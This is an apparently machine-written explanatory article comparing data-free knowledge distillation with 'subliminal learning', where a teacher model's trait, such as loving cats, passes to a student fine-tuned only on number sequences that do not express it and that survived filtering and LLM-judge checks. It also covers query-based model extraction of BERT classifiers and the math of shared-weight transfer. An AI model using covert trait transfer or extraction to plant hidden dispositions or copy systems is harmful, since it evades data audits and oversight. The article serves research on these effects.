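# How data-free distillation differs from trait transfer through sampled number sequences

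## What are the two kinds of experiment being compared?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers adopted the method because large networks are expensive to run, and a small student can keep much of a large teacher's accuracy. The student does not have to be trained on the teacher's training data. Since about 2017, researchers have trained students on synthetic images, pictures from unrelated collections and random noise, an approach usually called data-free distillation.

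In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a related effect in language models, which they named subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. In their main experiment, as restated in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a second copy of the model on those numbers alone, and it came to prefer owls, although the numbers never mentioned them. A specific disposition like this is a trait, and trait transfer is its passage from teacher to student through data that does not express it.

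Later papers routinely call the result surprising. The more closely the two kinds of experiment match in their details, the less it should have surprised anyone who knew the distillation literature.

### What a soft label contains

An image classifier gives a raw score to every class it knows. These scores are its logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

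qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is the temperature, normally set to 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, giving unlikely classes a larger share of the probability. Language models end in the same function. Their classes are tokens, which are the words, word fragments or digits that make up text, and they produce one distribution for each position in the text.

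The name "distillation" and the standard recipe come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their starting point was that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Some invented logits for such a picture show what happens to this information.

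| Class | Teacher's logit | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 4 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 0.9975 | 0.786 | 1 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Carrot | −2 | 0.000006 | 0.039 | 0 |

The hard label here is the teacher's top choice, so it is the same for every picture the teacher classes as a BMW. The soft label is the teacher's whole distribution, which differs from one BMW to the next. If the car is orange and photographed from an odd angle, the scores for truck and carrot might swap while the hard label stays the same. At temperature 1, truck is already about 400 times as probable as carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Raising the temperature to 4 makes them large enough to matter.

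To train the student, Hinton and colleagues combine two terms. Written out, with H for the cross-entropy between a target distribution and the student's, the loss is

L = T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + λ · H(y, q(1)), where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The first term compares the teacher's soft label p with the student's distribution q, both at temperature T. The second compares the student's ordinary output with the correct answer y, if one is available. The weight λ is usually small. The factor T² compensates for the soft term's gradients, which shrink as 1/T², so that changing the temperature doesn't also change the balance between the two terms.

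Hard and soft labels produce different gradients. For each class, the soft term (before the factor T²) pushes the student's logit by an amount proportional to qᵢ − pᵢ. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three classes a probability of one third. A hard label pushes the truck and carrot logits down equally. The soft label at temperature 4 pushes the carrot logit down nearly twice as hard as the truck logit, so the student learns something about carrots from a picture of a car. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures, the soft term becomes equivalent to matching the teacher's logits directly, up to a constant added to all of them. Researchers therefore often use the terms "logits" and "soft labels" almost interchangeably when they discuss distillation.

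Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20.

### Distillation without the original data

The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher. Hinton and colleagues found that the teacher's own training set works well for this, and they noted that unlabelled data could work too. Unlabelled data is enough for the first term of the loss, which needs only inputs and a teacher to run on them, because the correct answers appear only in the second term.

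Someone who has a trained model and wants a smaller one can still use distillation when the training data is unavailable, which is common. Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, consider datasets that are too large to release or, like biometric data, too private. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) adds data that has been lost or corrupted. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, mention commercial secrecy, since companies have paid to collect and label their data. They also give the example of Facebook's DeepFace model, which was trained on four million confidential photographs of faces.

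One response is to reconstruct something like the missing data. Lopes and colleagues propose that whoever trains the teacher should release it with a summary of its internal activations. The person who wants the smaller model starts from an image of random noise, adjusts the pixels until the teacher's activations match the summary, and repeats this to build a transfer set. Other groups train a second network to generate suitable inputs. Both methods take a lot of computation, and the images often look nothing like the originals.

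Nayak and colleagues asked whether the reconstruction was necessary at all. They took classifiers of digits, clothing and everyday objects and used three sorts of transfer set: random pixels, computer-generated scenes, and photographs of something else, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Since no correct answer exists for a picture of noise, they dropped the second term of the loss:

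L = Σₓ H(p(T), q(T)), summed over the inputs x in the transfer set

A classifier tends to assign most noise images to a handful of its classes, so Nayak and colleagues also tried transfer sets with roughly the same number of images for each class the teacher predicted. Their students were smaller than their teachers or had a different architecture. For instance, one student was a version of its teacher with half the filters, and another was a ResNet that learned from an Inception network. They tested the students on real images from the original task, and accuracy ranged from close to the teacher's to little better than guessing.

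### The number-sequence experiment, step by step

Among later papers, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives an especially full description of the procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced. Several other groups have repeated the procedure with small changes.

The number-sequence experiment begins with a base model, which in most of this work is an open chat model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To make the teacher, the experimenters give the base model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. They tell the model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, and ask it to let this love show in its answers. This teacher has the same weights as the base model. Blank and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues also made teachers by fine-tuning, which puts the trait in the weights. In *Subliminal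 Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replace the prompt with a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour.

The teacher then receives thousands of requests to continue a list of numbers. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the request gives 796, 689 and 494 and asks for at most ten more numbers of up to three digits. The teacher answered with 873, 762, 654, 546, 435, 324, 213 and 102. The requests come from templates with interchangeable phrases, which can produce about 640,000 different requests according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The experimenters draw one token at random from that distribution and record only that token, which is a hard label. Unlike the hard label in the BMW example, it may not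 be the teacher's top choice.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, then filter the answers, keeping only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. This would remove an answer containing a remark about cats. But because the filter checks only format, it would not catch a cat-loving model that wrote more nines because of a cat's nine lives, a possibility that Hadley and Gultepe raise. They report that Cloud and colleagues looked for such clues using several methods, including having other language models judge the number lists, and that none identified the trait.

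The student is a fresh copy of the base model, without the prompt about cats. It gets about 10,000 of the surviving pairs of request and answer, although Hadley and Gultepe use 30,000. The usual training method is LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. For a request x and the teacher's answer y, the loss is the student's negative log-probability of that answer:

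L = −log p(y | x), averaged over the dataset

For each token, this loss is the cross-entropy H from the distillation loss, with the sampled token as the target. Hu and colleagues point out that, before any filtering, its average over the teacher's random draws equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when they are the same. They therefore class the version with a prompted teacher as context distillation, in which a model learns to behave without a prompt as it did with one.

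Finally, the experimenters ask the student about animals, often with the question "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Nief and colleagues put 50 such questions to each student, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain the name of the target animal. This method is crude. For example, they report that students of wolf-loving teachers often name the wolverine, so the scorer has to decide whether to count "wolverine" as "wolf".

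Fine-tuning on any kind of numbers can change what a model says about animals, so a raised count alone doesn't show that a trait has transferred. Hu and colleagues note that Qwen students sometimes give "Qwen" as their favourite animal. Careful versions of the experiment therefore include a control student, trained the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Morgulis and Hewitt define a trait as transferred if the student is more likely to express it than both the base model and the control student.

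In the replication by Nief and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers before fine-tuning and 39.0% after. The 9.5% comes from the untouched base model, not a control student, so the comparison does not separate the influence of the cat-loving teacher from that of number training in general. Cats are also among the more favourable cases, and some animals and some models show no effect.

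### The usual contrasts

Both designs are distillation in the broad sense of training one model on another's outputs, and some of the newer papers use the word in their titles. Hadley and Gultepe also connect the number sequences with "dark knowledge", the traditional term for what a student learns from soft labels beyond the correct answers. On the usual account, however, the two designs differ at nearly every step.

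| | Data-free distillation | Number-sequence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the teacher | Random noise or unrelated images | Requests to continue a list of numbers |
| Signal | Soft labels: the teacher's full distribution over classes | Hard labels: one sampled token at each position |
| Purpose | To copy a whole classifier, usually into a smaller network, when its training data is unavailable | To find out whether one trait passes through data that does not express it |
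| Student's starting point | A separate network, often smaller or of another architecture | A fresh copy of the teacher's base model |
| Filtering | No filter on outputs; Nayak and colleagues select inputs to balance the teacher's predicted classes | Removal of every answer that is not a plain list of numbers |
| Outputs tested | The same classes as in training, now on real images | Statements about a favourite animal, which never occur in the training data |
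| Measure of success | Accuracy on the original task, next to the teacher's | How often the student names the animal, next to the base model and a control student |

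## What did distillation on noise and unrelated inputs achieve?

Nayak and colleagues found that distillation on noise or unrelated images can work very well or hardly at all. They used teachers trained on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The transfer sets contained random pixels, computer-generated scenes or photographs of house numbers. None was larger than the teacher's own training set, which had 60,000 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

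The table shows the students' accuracy on real test images, as percentages rounded to one decimal place. The second figure in a cell is the accuracy with augmentation, meaning the experimenters scaled, rotated or flipped the transfer images during training, or added noise to them. In a balanced set, the teacher assigns roughly the same number of images to each class.

| Transfer set | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
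|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.6 / 89.0 | 33.5 / 38.4 | 14.4 / 47.5 | 2.1 / 3.3 |
| Noise, balanced | 92.9 / 95.8 | 70.2 / 74.3 | 31.3 / 67.4 | 5.4 / 18.2 |
| Synthetic scenes | 93.7 / 97.1 | 46.6 / 72.7 | 36.6 / 72.4 | 5.2 / 17.5 |
| Synthetic scenes, balanced | 96.1 / 98.5 | 66.4 / 83.4 | 47.2 / 75.8 | 8.8 / 22.3 |
| House numbers | 97.8 / 98.8 | 80.9 / 83.9 | 40.5 / 72.3 | 17.6 / 40.6 |
| House numbers and other photographs, balanced | 98.8 / 99.0 | 81.6 / 84.8 | 64.9 / 79.2 | 45.2 / 67.2 |
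| Teacher's own training images | 99.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 69.7 |
| (Teacher's accuracy) | 99.3 | 90.8 | 83.0 | 79.1 |

After training only on noise, the MNIST student correctly classified 81.62% of real handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. With balanced noise, it classified 92.88% correctly. On CIFAR-100, a harder task where guessing gives 1%, the student reached only 5.40% with balanced noise, or 18.20% with augmentation.

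Photographs did much better, although some were related to the teacher's training data. House numbers are digits, so they unsurprisingly suit an MNIST teacher. To balance the house numbers, Nayak and colleagues added pictures from TinyImageNet, a general collection that may include some of the CIFAR classes. To check whether this overlap mattered, they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with celebrity faces instead, and accuracy fell only from 79.19% to 75.87%. With photographs from the CIFAR-100 classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10, it was 79.13%.

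Shared weights cannot explain these results, since every student was smaller than its teacher or had a different architecture. In a further test, a ResNet-18 student learned CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-34 teacher using the balanced photographs. The teacher's accuracy was 95.58% and the student's was 92.92%. The same kind of student reached 94.34% when it learned from the teacher's original training images, so replacing all of those images with the photographs lowered accuracy by 1.42 percentage points.

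### Why the balance of classes matters

A classifier has to assign every input to a class, even noise. The CIFAR-10 teacher put 49,971 of 50,000 noise images in a single class and none in six others. The MNIST teacher's labels were more evenly spread. It classified almost half of its 60,000 noise images as 8s, but assigned at least 233 to every digit. This difference in balance probably explains much of the gap between 81.62% on MNIST and 14.38% on CIFAR-10 with unbalanced noise.

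Nayak and colleagues explain the problem in terms of decision boundaries. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each assigned to a class, and its decision boundaries are the borders between them. A student needs boundaries in roughly the same places as the teacher's to classify real images the same way. Images from the middle of a region reveal little about where it ends. A student trained almost entirely on such images from one region can match the teacher's top prediction by predicting the same class for every input, and the positions of its boundaries are then arbitrary.

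Their remedy is a quota. For a transfer set of N images and a teacher with C classes, each class may have at most N/C images, rounded down. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take an image from the first collection and run the teacher on it.
2. Keep the image if the teacher's top class is still below its quota, and discard it otherwise.
3. Continue until every class is full. If the collection runs out first, go on to the next one, for instance from house numbers to TinyImageNet.
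4. Train the student on the chosen images with the teacher's soft labels.

The method uses the teacher's top class only to select images. A noise image selected for the "ship" quota looks nothing like a ship. Selection also takes little compute because the teacher runs once per image, whereas some methods that reconstruct training data need thousands of optimisation steps for each one.

Nayak and colleagues also tested the effect of class balance separately from that of image type. They kept the transfer set at about 10,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures and varied how many classes these came from. With two classes, the student's accuracy was 19.56%, about what it would score if it could recognise only those two classes. With all ten, it was 71.24%. With unrelated photographs, the corresponding figures were 23.36% and 44.42%. Balance helped in both cases, but the balanced set of unrelated photographs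 still produced a less accurate student than the balanced set of CIFAR-10 pictures.

In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) used different transfer sets to train randomly initialized students to copy a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 student reached 69.24% accuracy with noise, 94.02% with shader images (abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs), and 95.98% with the teacher's own training images. Photographs of aircraft gave only 11.39%, probably because the teacher put most of them in CIFAR-10's aeroplane class.

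Frank and Davis measure balance by counting how often the teacher predicts each class and computing the entropy of these frequencies as a share of its maximum. A value of 1 means that all classes are equally common. The shader images scored 0.939 and the aircraft images 0.116. Variety within each class also mattered. The shader student fell from 94.02% to 31.84% without augmentation or blending of image pairs. Frank and Davis compare distillation to sampling a signal. A student can reconstruct the teacher's function from many kinds of input if they cover enough of the function.

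Noise remains a weak transfer set in current work. In *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained students on images of random pixels, each labeled only with the teacher's top choice. The students reached 96.54% on MNIST but 42.05% on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, and scored near chance on the more complex datasets. Vo and colleagues got better results with synthetic images that have structure at several scales. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) starts from noise and adjusts it using the teacher's outputs, but not its weights or gradients.

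### Copying a language model with random words

The closest early parallel to the number-sequence experiment comes from computer security research on model extraction, in which an attacker who can only query a model trains a copy on its replies. The attacked model, called the "victim", corresponds to the teacher.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, extracted models built on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained and released publicly. Each teacher was a copy of BERT fine-tuned for one task. The student began as the public version of BERT and never saw a real example of the task. In one condition, the queries were strings of random words. A teacher that judged whether sentences were positive or negative rated one such query, "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society", 99.45% positive. In the other, the queries were built from Wikipedia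 sentences or paragraphs.

Some tasks needed more than random words. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the model answers questions from a given paragraph. Krishna and colleagues made questions by drawing words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "What" in front and adding a question mark. In MNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three words.

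The MNLI recipe addresses class balance. When the two sentences were unrelated, the teacher almost never predicted that one followed from the other, and a student trained on such pairs from Wikipedia reached only 52.0% accuracy. Making the second sentence a copy of the first with three words replaced raised this to 76.0%. Krishna and colleagues had met the same problem with text that Nayak and colleagues met with images.

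The next table gives each student's accuracy on real examples of the task, followed by its agreement with the teacher, which is the share of those examples on which the two gave the same answer. SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The number of queries equals the size of the teacher's training set.

| Task | Teacher's accuracy | Random words | Wikipedia, soft labels | Wikipedia, hard labels |
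|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 93.1 | 90.1 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 94.9 | 91.3 / 94.2 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 85.8 | 76.3 / 80.4 | 77.8 / 82.2 | 77.1 / 80.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 76.1 | Training failed | 66.8 / 72.5 | 66.0 / 73.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | Not applicable | 86.1 / 86.6 |

The BoolQ results are weaker than they look, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With fifty times as many queries, the BoolQ student improved to 72.7%. In reading comprehension, ten times as many random queries raised the score from 79.1 to 85.8. The experimenters estimated that even the most expensive attack would have cost about $500.

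When the student received only the teacher's top choice instead of its probabilities, accuracy fell by less than one point on each of the three classification tasks. These runs used Wikipedia text, so they don't show how well top choices alone work with random words in classification. In reading comprehension, the teacher returned only a stretch of text as its answer, and random queries still worked.

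Krishna and colleagues also tested teachers and students that started from different pretrained models. On MNLI, a BERT-base student reached 75.7% with a BERT-base teacher and 72.5% with a BERT-large teacher. Matching the models helped, but using a stronger student helped at least as much: BERT-large reached 76.3% with the BERT-base teacher. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, XLNet, a separately developed language model, copied a BERT-large teacher better than BERT-large did, scoring 89.2 against 86.1 on Wikipedia queries and 80.9 against 79.1 on random ones. XLNet also did better than BERT-large when trained on the real SQuAD data, which may fully explain its advantage.

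The student evidently needed some prior knowledge of language from pretraining, but that knowledge did not have to come from the teacher's own base model. QANet, which was not pretrained, scored 79.5 when trained on the teacher's answers to real SQuAD questions, but only 55.9 when trained on answers to random queries.

Krishna and colleagues also trained five SQuAD teachers that differed only in their random seed. The teachers' answers agreed closely on real test questions, with an average F1 of 90.4, but the average fell to 41.2 on random queries, so much of how a teacher answers nonsense is peculiar to that teacher. Students learned more from random queries on which all five teachers tended to agree than from the same number of other random queries. For copying the task, the useful part of a teacher's answers was therefore what it shared with other models trained on the same task.

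Distillation in language-model pretraining now also uses artificial inputs. A small student model usually learns to match a larger teacher only on ordinary text. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) reports a gain when the student also matches the teacher on perturbed inputs, but little benefit or harm from the same perturbations when the student has no teacher and learns to predict the original next token.

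### Accuracy is not fidelity

A student can do a task as well as its teacher without being a faithful copy. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time may make quite different mistakes. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, therefore separate a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Their main measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement:

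agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[top class of teacher on xᵢ = top class of student on xᵢ]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the two top classes are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over n test inputs. High agreement alone is poor evidence of copying. If one model is right on 95% of the inputs and another on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if they were trained independently. Stanton and colleagues allow for this by also training a student on an independent teacher and measuring how often that student agrees with the first teacher.

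On an easy task, distillation produced an almost exact copy of the teacher. Teacher and student were both LeNet-5s, a small network architecture, and the teacher was trained on only 200 MNIST digits so that it made plenty of mistakes. After distillation on all 60,000 MNIST training images and a much larger collection of handwritten characters, the student's predictions matched the teacher's on over 99% of test images.

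They then tried a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, again with a student of the same architecture. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even when they added up to 50,000 artificial images to the transfer set. As the set grew, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. With the smallest sets, it was more accurate than its teacher, so it had not fully copied the teacher's predictions.

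The gap remained when the teacher was an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Students agreed with their teacher at most 86% of the time, and students of an entirely different teacher often agreed with it nearly as much, so most of the agreement came from both models being good at the task. Random noise and images of house numbers can replace missing data, but in this test, adding them to the real images made the results worse on every measure.

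Stanton and colleagues traced most of the student's failure to match the teacher to optimisation, because the student did not match the teacher even on its training images. Student size was not the main obstacle, since a student with the teacher's architecture can in principle represent the same function. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images after the usual 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000.

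This led them to test the student's starting point. They mixed the teacher's final weights θₜ with random weights θᵣ:

θₛ = λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ

At λ = 0 the student starts from random weights, and at λ = 1 it starts with the teacher's trained weights. Up to λ = 0.25, training ended in a poor solution far from the teacher's. At λ = 0.375, the student's agreement with the teacher on the transfer set jumped to nearly 100%.

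Starting students from the weights the teacher had before its own training had no such measurable effect on fidelity. Over ten trials, test agreement with the teacher averaged 77.1% for these students and 77.2% for students with other random weights. Students with the teacher's initial weights had internal activations slightly more like the teacher's. This teacher had gone through full training from random weights, whereas a prompted teacher in the number-sequence experiment has exactly the weights from which its student starts.

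### More recent measurements of fidelity

Stanton and colleagues found that the student that matches its teacher most closely is often not the most accurate. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) revised this finding in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by varying the amount of data. They trained pairs of students that differed only in their targets. One learned from the teacher's soft labels and the other from the correct answers. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, distillation raised accuracy by 2.1 points, from 74.4%. On a tenth of the set, it raised accuracy by 25.5 points, from 35.4%.

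Softer targets alone do not produce this gain. Label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to all the others equally, added less than half a point on the same tenth of the data. The accuracy gain from distillation closely tracked how much more the student agreed with the teacher (its fidelity) than its label-trained partner did, so the student does benefit from imitating the teacher when data is scarce.

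Lanzillotta and colleagues used an artificial extension of CIFAR-10 to give students up to twenty times as much data as the teacher had seen. Agreement still levelled off below 100%, even for students larger than their teacher. They advise caution about this result because they had not tuned the training settings for it. In another test, giving teacher and student the same initial weights did not make their internal features more alike.

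Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give a less favourable account, based on more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text. In their main experiments, every student began from the teacher's initial weights. They compared distilled students with two controls: a network trained on the correct answers without a teacher, and a student whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability, leaving it nothing to learn from that teacher. The second control often had the best accuracy. Distillation made some students measurably more like their teachers, but the effect was often small and varied between datasets.

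Where the effect was substantial, the student's agreement with the teacher tended to rise more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. This is consistent with copying, since any competent model will share the teacher's correct answers but is less likely to make the same errors independently. Accuracy can therefore miss some of what a student has picked up, as well as side properties such as adversarial weaknesses.

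Three papers from 2026 treat the distinction between accuracy and fidelity as settled. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, teacher-student agreement was about the same for four pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10, although only some of the students gained accuracy from distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* argues that developers should report which of the teacher's properties a student has lost, as well as the score it has kept. In security research, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* similarly gives a copied language model one score for correct answers on six tasks and another for how closely its responses match the original's.

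Before the number-sequence experiment, earlier work had firmly established that a student could learn a task from a teacher with a different architecture without seeing any real examples, as long as the inputs were varied enough to elicit all the teacher's classes. Students rarely copied the teacher exactly, and the clearest cases involved either a very easy task or a student that started close to the teacher's final weights.

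## Why would a shared starting point let unrelated data carry a trait?

Nayak and colleagues showed that data-free distillation works without shared weights. By contrast, according to later papers, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed mainly between models that started from the same weights, and they gave a mathematical argument for why. The argument is easiest to follow with the small image classifier they used to illustrate it.

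### A digit classifier with three spare outputs

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, rebuilt the classifier with slightly larger layers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Create a network with random weights and make a copy of it. The network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, passes them through two hidden layers of 512 units each, and ends in 13 outputs. Ten of these stand for the digits. The other three, the auxiliary outputs, stand for nothing.
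2. Train one copy, the teacher, on real digits, using a loss that covers only the ten digit outputs.
3. Run the teacher on images of random noise and record its three auxiliary outputs.
4. Train the other copy, the student, to match the teacher's softmax distribution over those three outputs. The student's digit outputs do not enter the loss.
5. Show the student real digits and read its ten digit outputs.

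The student classified 54.3% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though its training used neither digits nor the outputs that gave the answers. Blank and colleagues reported the original result as over 50%, also with three auxiliary outputs.

The teacher's auxiliary outputs carry information about which digit a picture shows. Each output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. The teacher's loss does not include these outputs, so training leaves the weights in the sums at their random starting values. But training changes the hidden units, which changes the auxiliary outputs too. Chauhan and Shah estimate that, on real pictures, the three outputs together carry about 1.9 of a possible 3.3 bits of this information.

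In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared students with different starting points, using a network with one hidden layer. A student that began with the teacher's initial weights reached 75.16%. One that began with different random weights reached 9.52%, about the same as a student with no distillation (8.37%). When only the hidden layer could change, a student with the shared start still reached 73.11%, so nearly all the useful learning happened in that layer.

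### The first-order argument

Call the common starting weights θ₀ and the teacher's trained weights θ₀ + D. The displacement D lists how far each weight moved while the teacher trained. Let a(x) be the outputs that the student will have to match on input x. If D is small, these outputs change almost linearly with it:

a_teacher(x) − a_start(x) ≈ J(x) D

Here J(x) is a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight at θ₀.

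The student also starts at θ₀, so its outputs initially differ from the teacher's by exactly this amount. Suppose that its loss is half the squared difference, averaged over the inputs. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the errors in the outputs and to their sensitivity to that weight. The student's first step is therefore

step = η · average of J(x)ᵀ [a_teacher(x) − a_start(x)] ≈ η F D, where F = average of J(x)ᵀ J(x)

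Here η is the learning rate, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. F depends on the starting weights, the inputs and the choice of outputs, but not on what the teacher learned. Multiplying the teacher's displacement D by F keeps the parts that affect the matched outputs and suppresses the rest.

To see whether the step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with D:

D · step ≈ η Dᵀ F D = η · average of ‖J(x) D‖²

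An average of squared lengths cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's displacement has no first-order effect on the matched outputs for any input in the transfer set. The derivation does not depend on what the inputs depict, so they can be digits, noise or anything else.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the version for soft labels, where F becomes the average of JᵀHJ. Here H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and p is the vector of the student's probabilities. This matrix cannot produce a negative overlap either.

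Moving closer to the teacher's weights doesn't by itself make the student behave like the teacher. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, restated in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), connects the two through the gradient of the teacher's loss. If the teacher took one small gradient step, D points in the direction of steepest descent of that loss at θ₀. Any small student step with a positive overlap with D then lowers the same loss for the student. Li and colleagues reach a similar result directly for the digit outputs. In their one-step version, the change in the student's logits for a picture can't go against the change that would improve the teacher's answer.

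A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. Let the hidden unit be w times the input, the digit output 3 times the hidden unit, and the auxiliary output 2 times the hidden unit. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. Training raises the teacher's w to 1.5, so for an input of 1 its digit output is 4.5 and its auxiliary output is 3. The student's auxiliary output is still 2. If only w can change, the student must raise it to 1.5 to match the teacher's auxiliary output. The student's digit output then rises from 3 to 4.5, the same as the teacher's, without any training on that output.

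Now suppose the student starts differently, with an auxiliary output of −2 times the hidden unit. To produce a 3, it needs w = −1.5, which makes its digit output −4.5. The student matches the auxiliary output exactly, but its digit output has the wrong sign.

The same thing goes wrong in a large network. A student with other starting weights has its own outputs a′(x) and its own sensitivities J′(x), and its first step is

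step ≈ η · average of J′ᵀ [a_start(x) − a′(x)] + η · (average of J′ᵀJ) D

The first term comes from the difference between two untrained networks and does not depend on what the teacher learned. The overlap of the second term with D is the average of (J′D) · (JD). With a shared start, J′ and J are the same, so this is a squared length. With different starts, it is the inner product of two different vectors and can have either sign. Madl measured such overlaps for teachers and students with different starts. They were zero or negative in every direction tested, and the students stayed at chance.

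### How much transfers

The argument implies only that the student's first small training step does not move it away from the teacher. The student could still learn almost nothing.

Madl therefore looked for a quantity that predicts the amount of transfer before the student trains. The best predictor was the cosine of the angle between the student's first step and D, which Madl calls coverage. It is 1 if the step points straight at the teacher and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. Madl trained students on 54 kinds of noise, which differed in such things as average brightness and the mix of coarse and fine detail. The rank correlation between coverage and the student's final accuracy was about 0.95, so ranking the kinds of noise by coverage gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

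Accuracy depends on the share of the student's step that goes in the teacher's direction. Madl found that accuracy was not predicted by DᵀFD, the quantity the theorem shows to be non-negative, measured along the teacher's direction (rank correlation −0.10), or by how much the student reduced its auxiliary loss (−0.13). Noise with a strong overall brightness produces large steps, but little of the movement is in that direction. When Madl mixed this noise with a more varied kind, holding the overall strength of the input fixed, coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042 and accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. Even with the better mixture, the student moved at nearly a right angle to the teacher's displacement.

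Madl also wrote down predictions for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The student trained on noise containing only fine detail reached 82.5% accuracy, close to the 81.5% predicted from coverage. Madl had expected this noise to work badly because digits are smooth shapes. It probably worked because telling digits apart depends on edges and strokes, which are also fine detail.

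Madl also trained teachers on digits with systematically scrambled labels. Their students learned the scrambled labelling too, so students learn what their particular teacher learned rather than just getting better at recognising digits.

Coverage is much less useful outside this setting. In a small transformer trained on images, its rank correlation with transfer was 0.45. Madl found that some traits pass between pretrained language models with different starting weights, which makes a measure based on those weights unreliable there.

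Different inputs work best here than in ordinary distillation. Nayak and colleagues got their weakest students from noise and their best from photographs. Li and colleagues found that noise transferred more than real MNIST digits did when the student matched auxiliary outputs. They suggest that digits vary in too few ways to reveal much of what changed in the teacher, whereas noise activates the hidden units more broadly. The two findings are compatible because a student tested on the same outputs it was trained to match needs inputs that show where the teacher's class boundaries lie, while a student matching auxiliary outputs needs inputs for which as much of D as possible affects those outputs.

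Adding auxiliary outputs also helps because each one adds a row to J and can expose another part of D. In Li and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose sharply as the number of auxiliary outputs went from one to ten, then levelled off at around 83%. Chauhan and Shah's student reached about 92.6% with half as many auxiliary outputs as hidden units.

### After the first step

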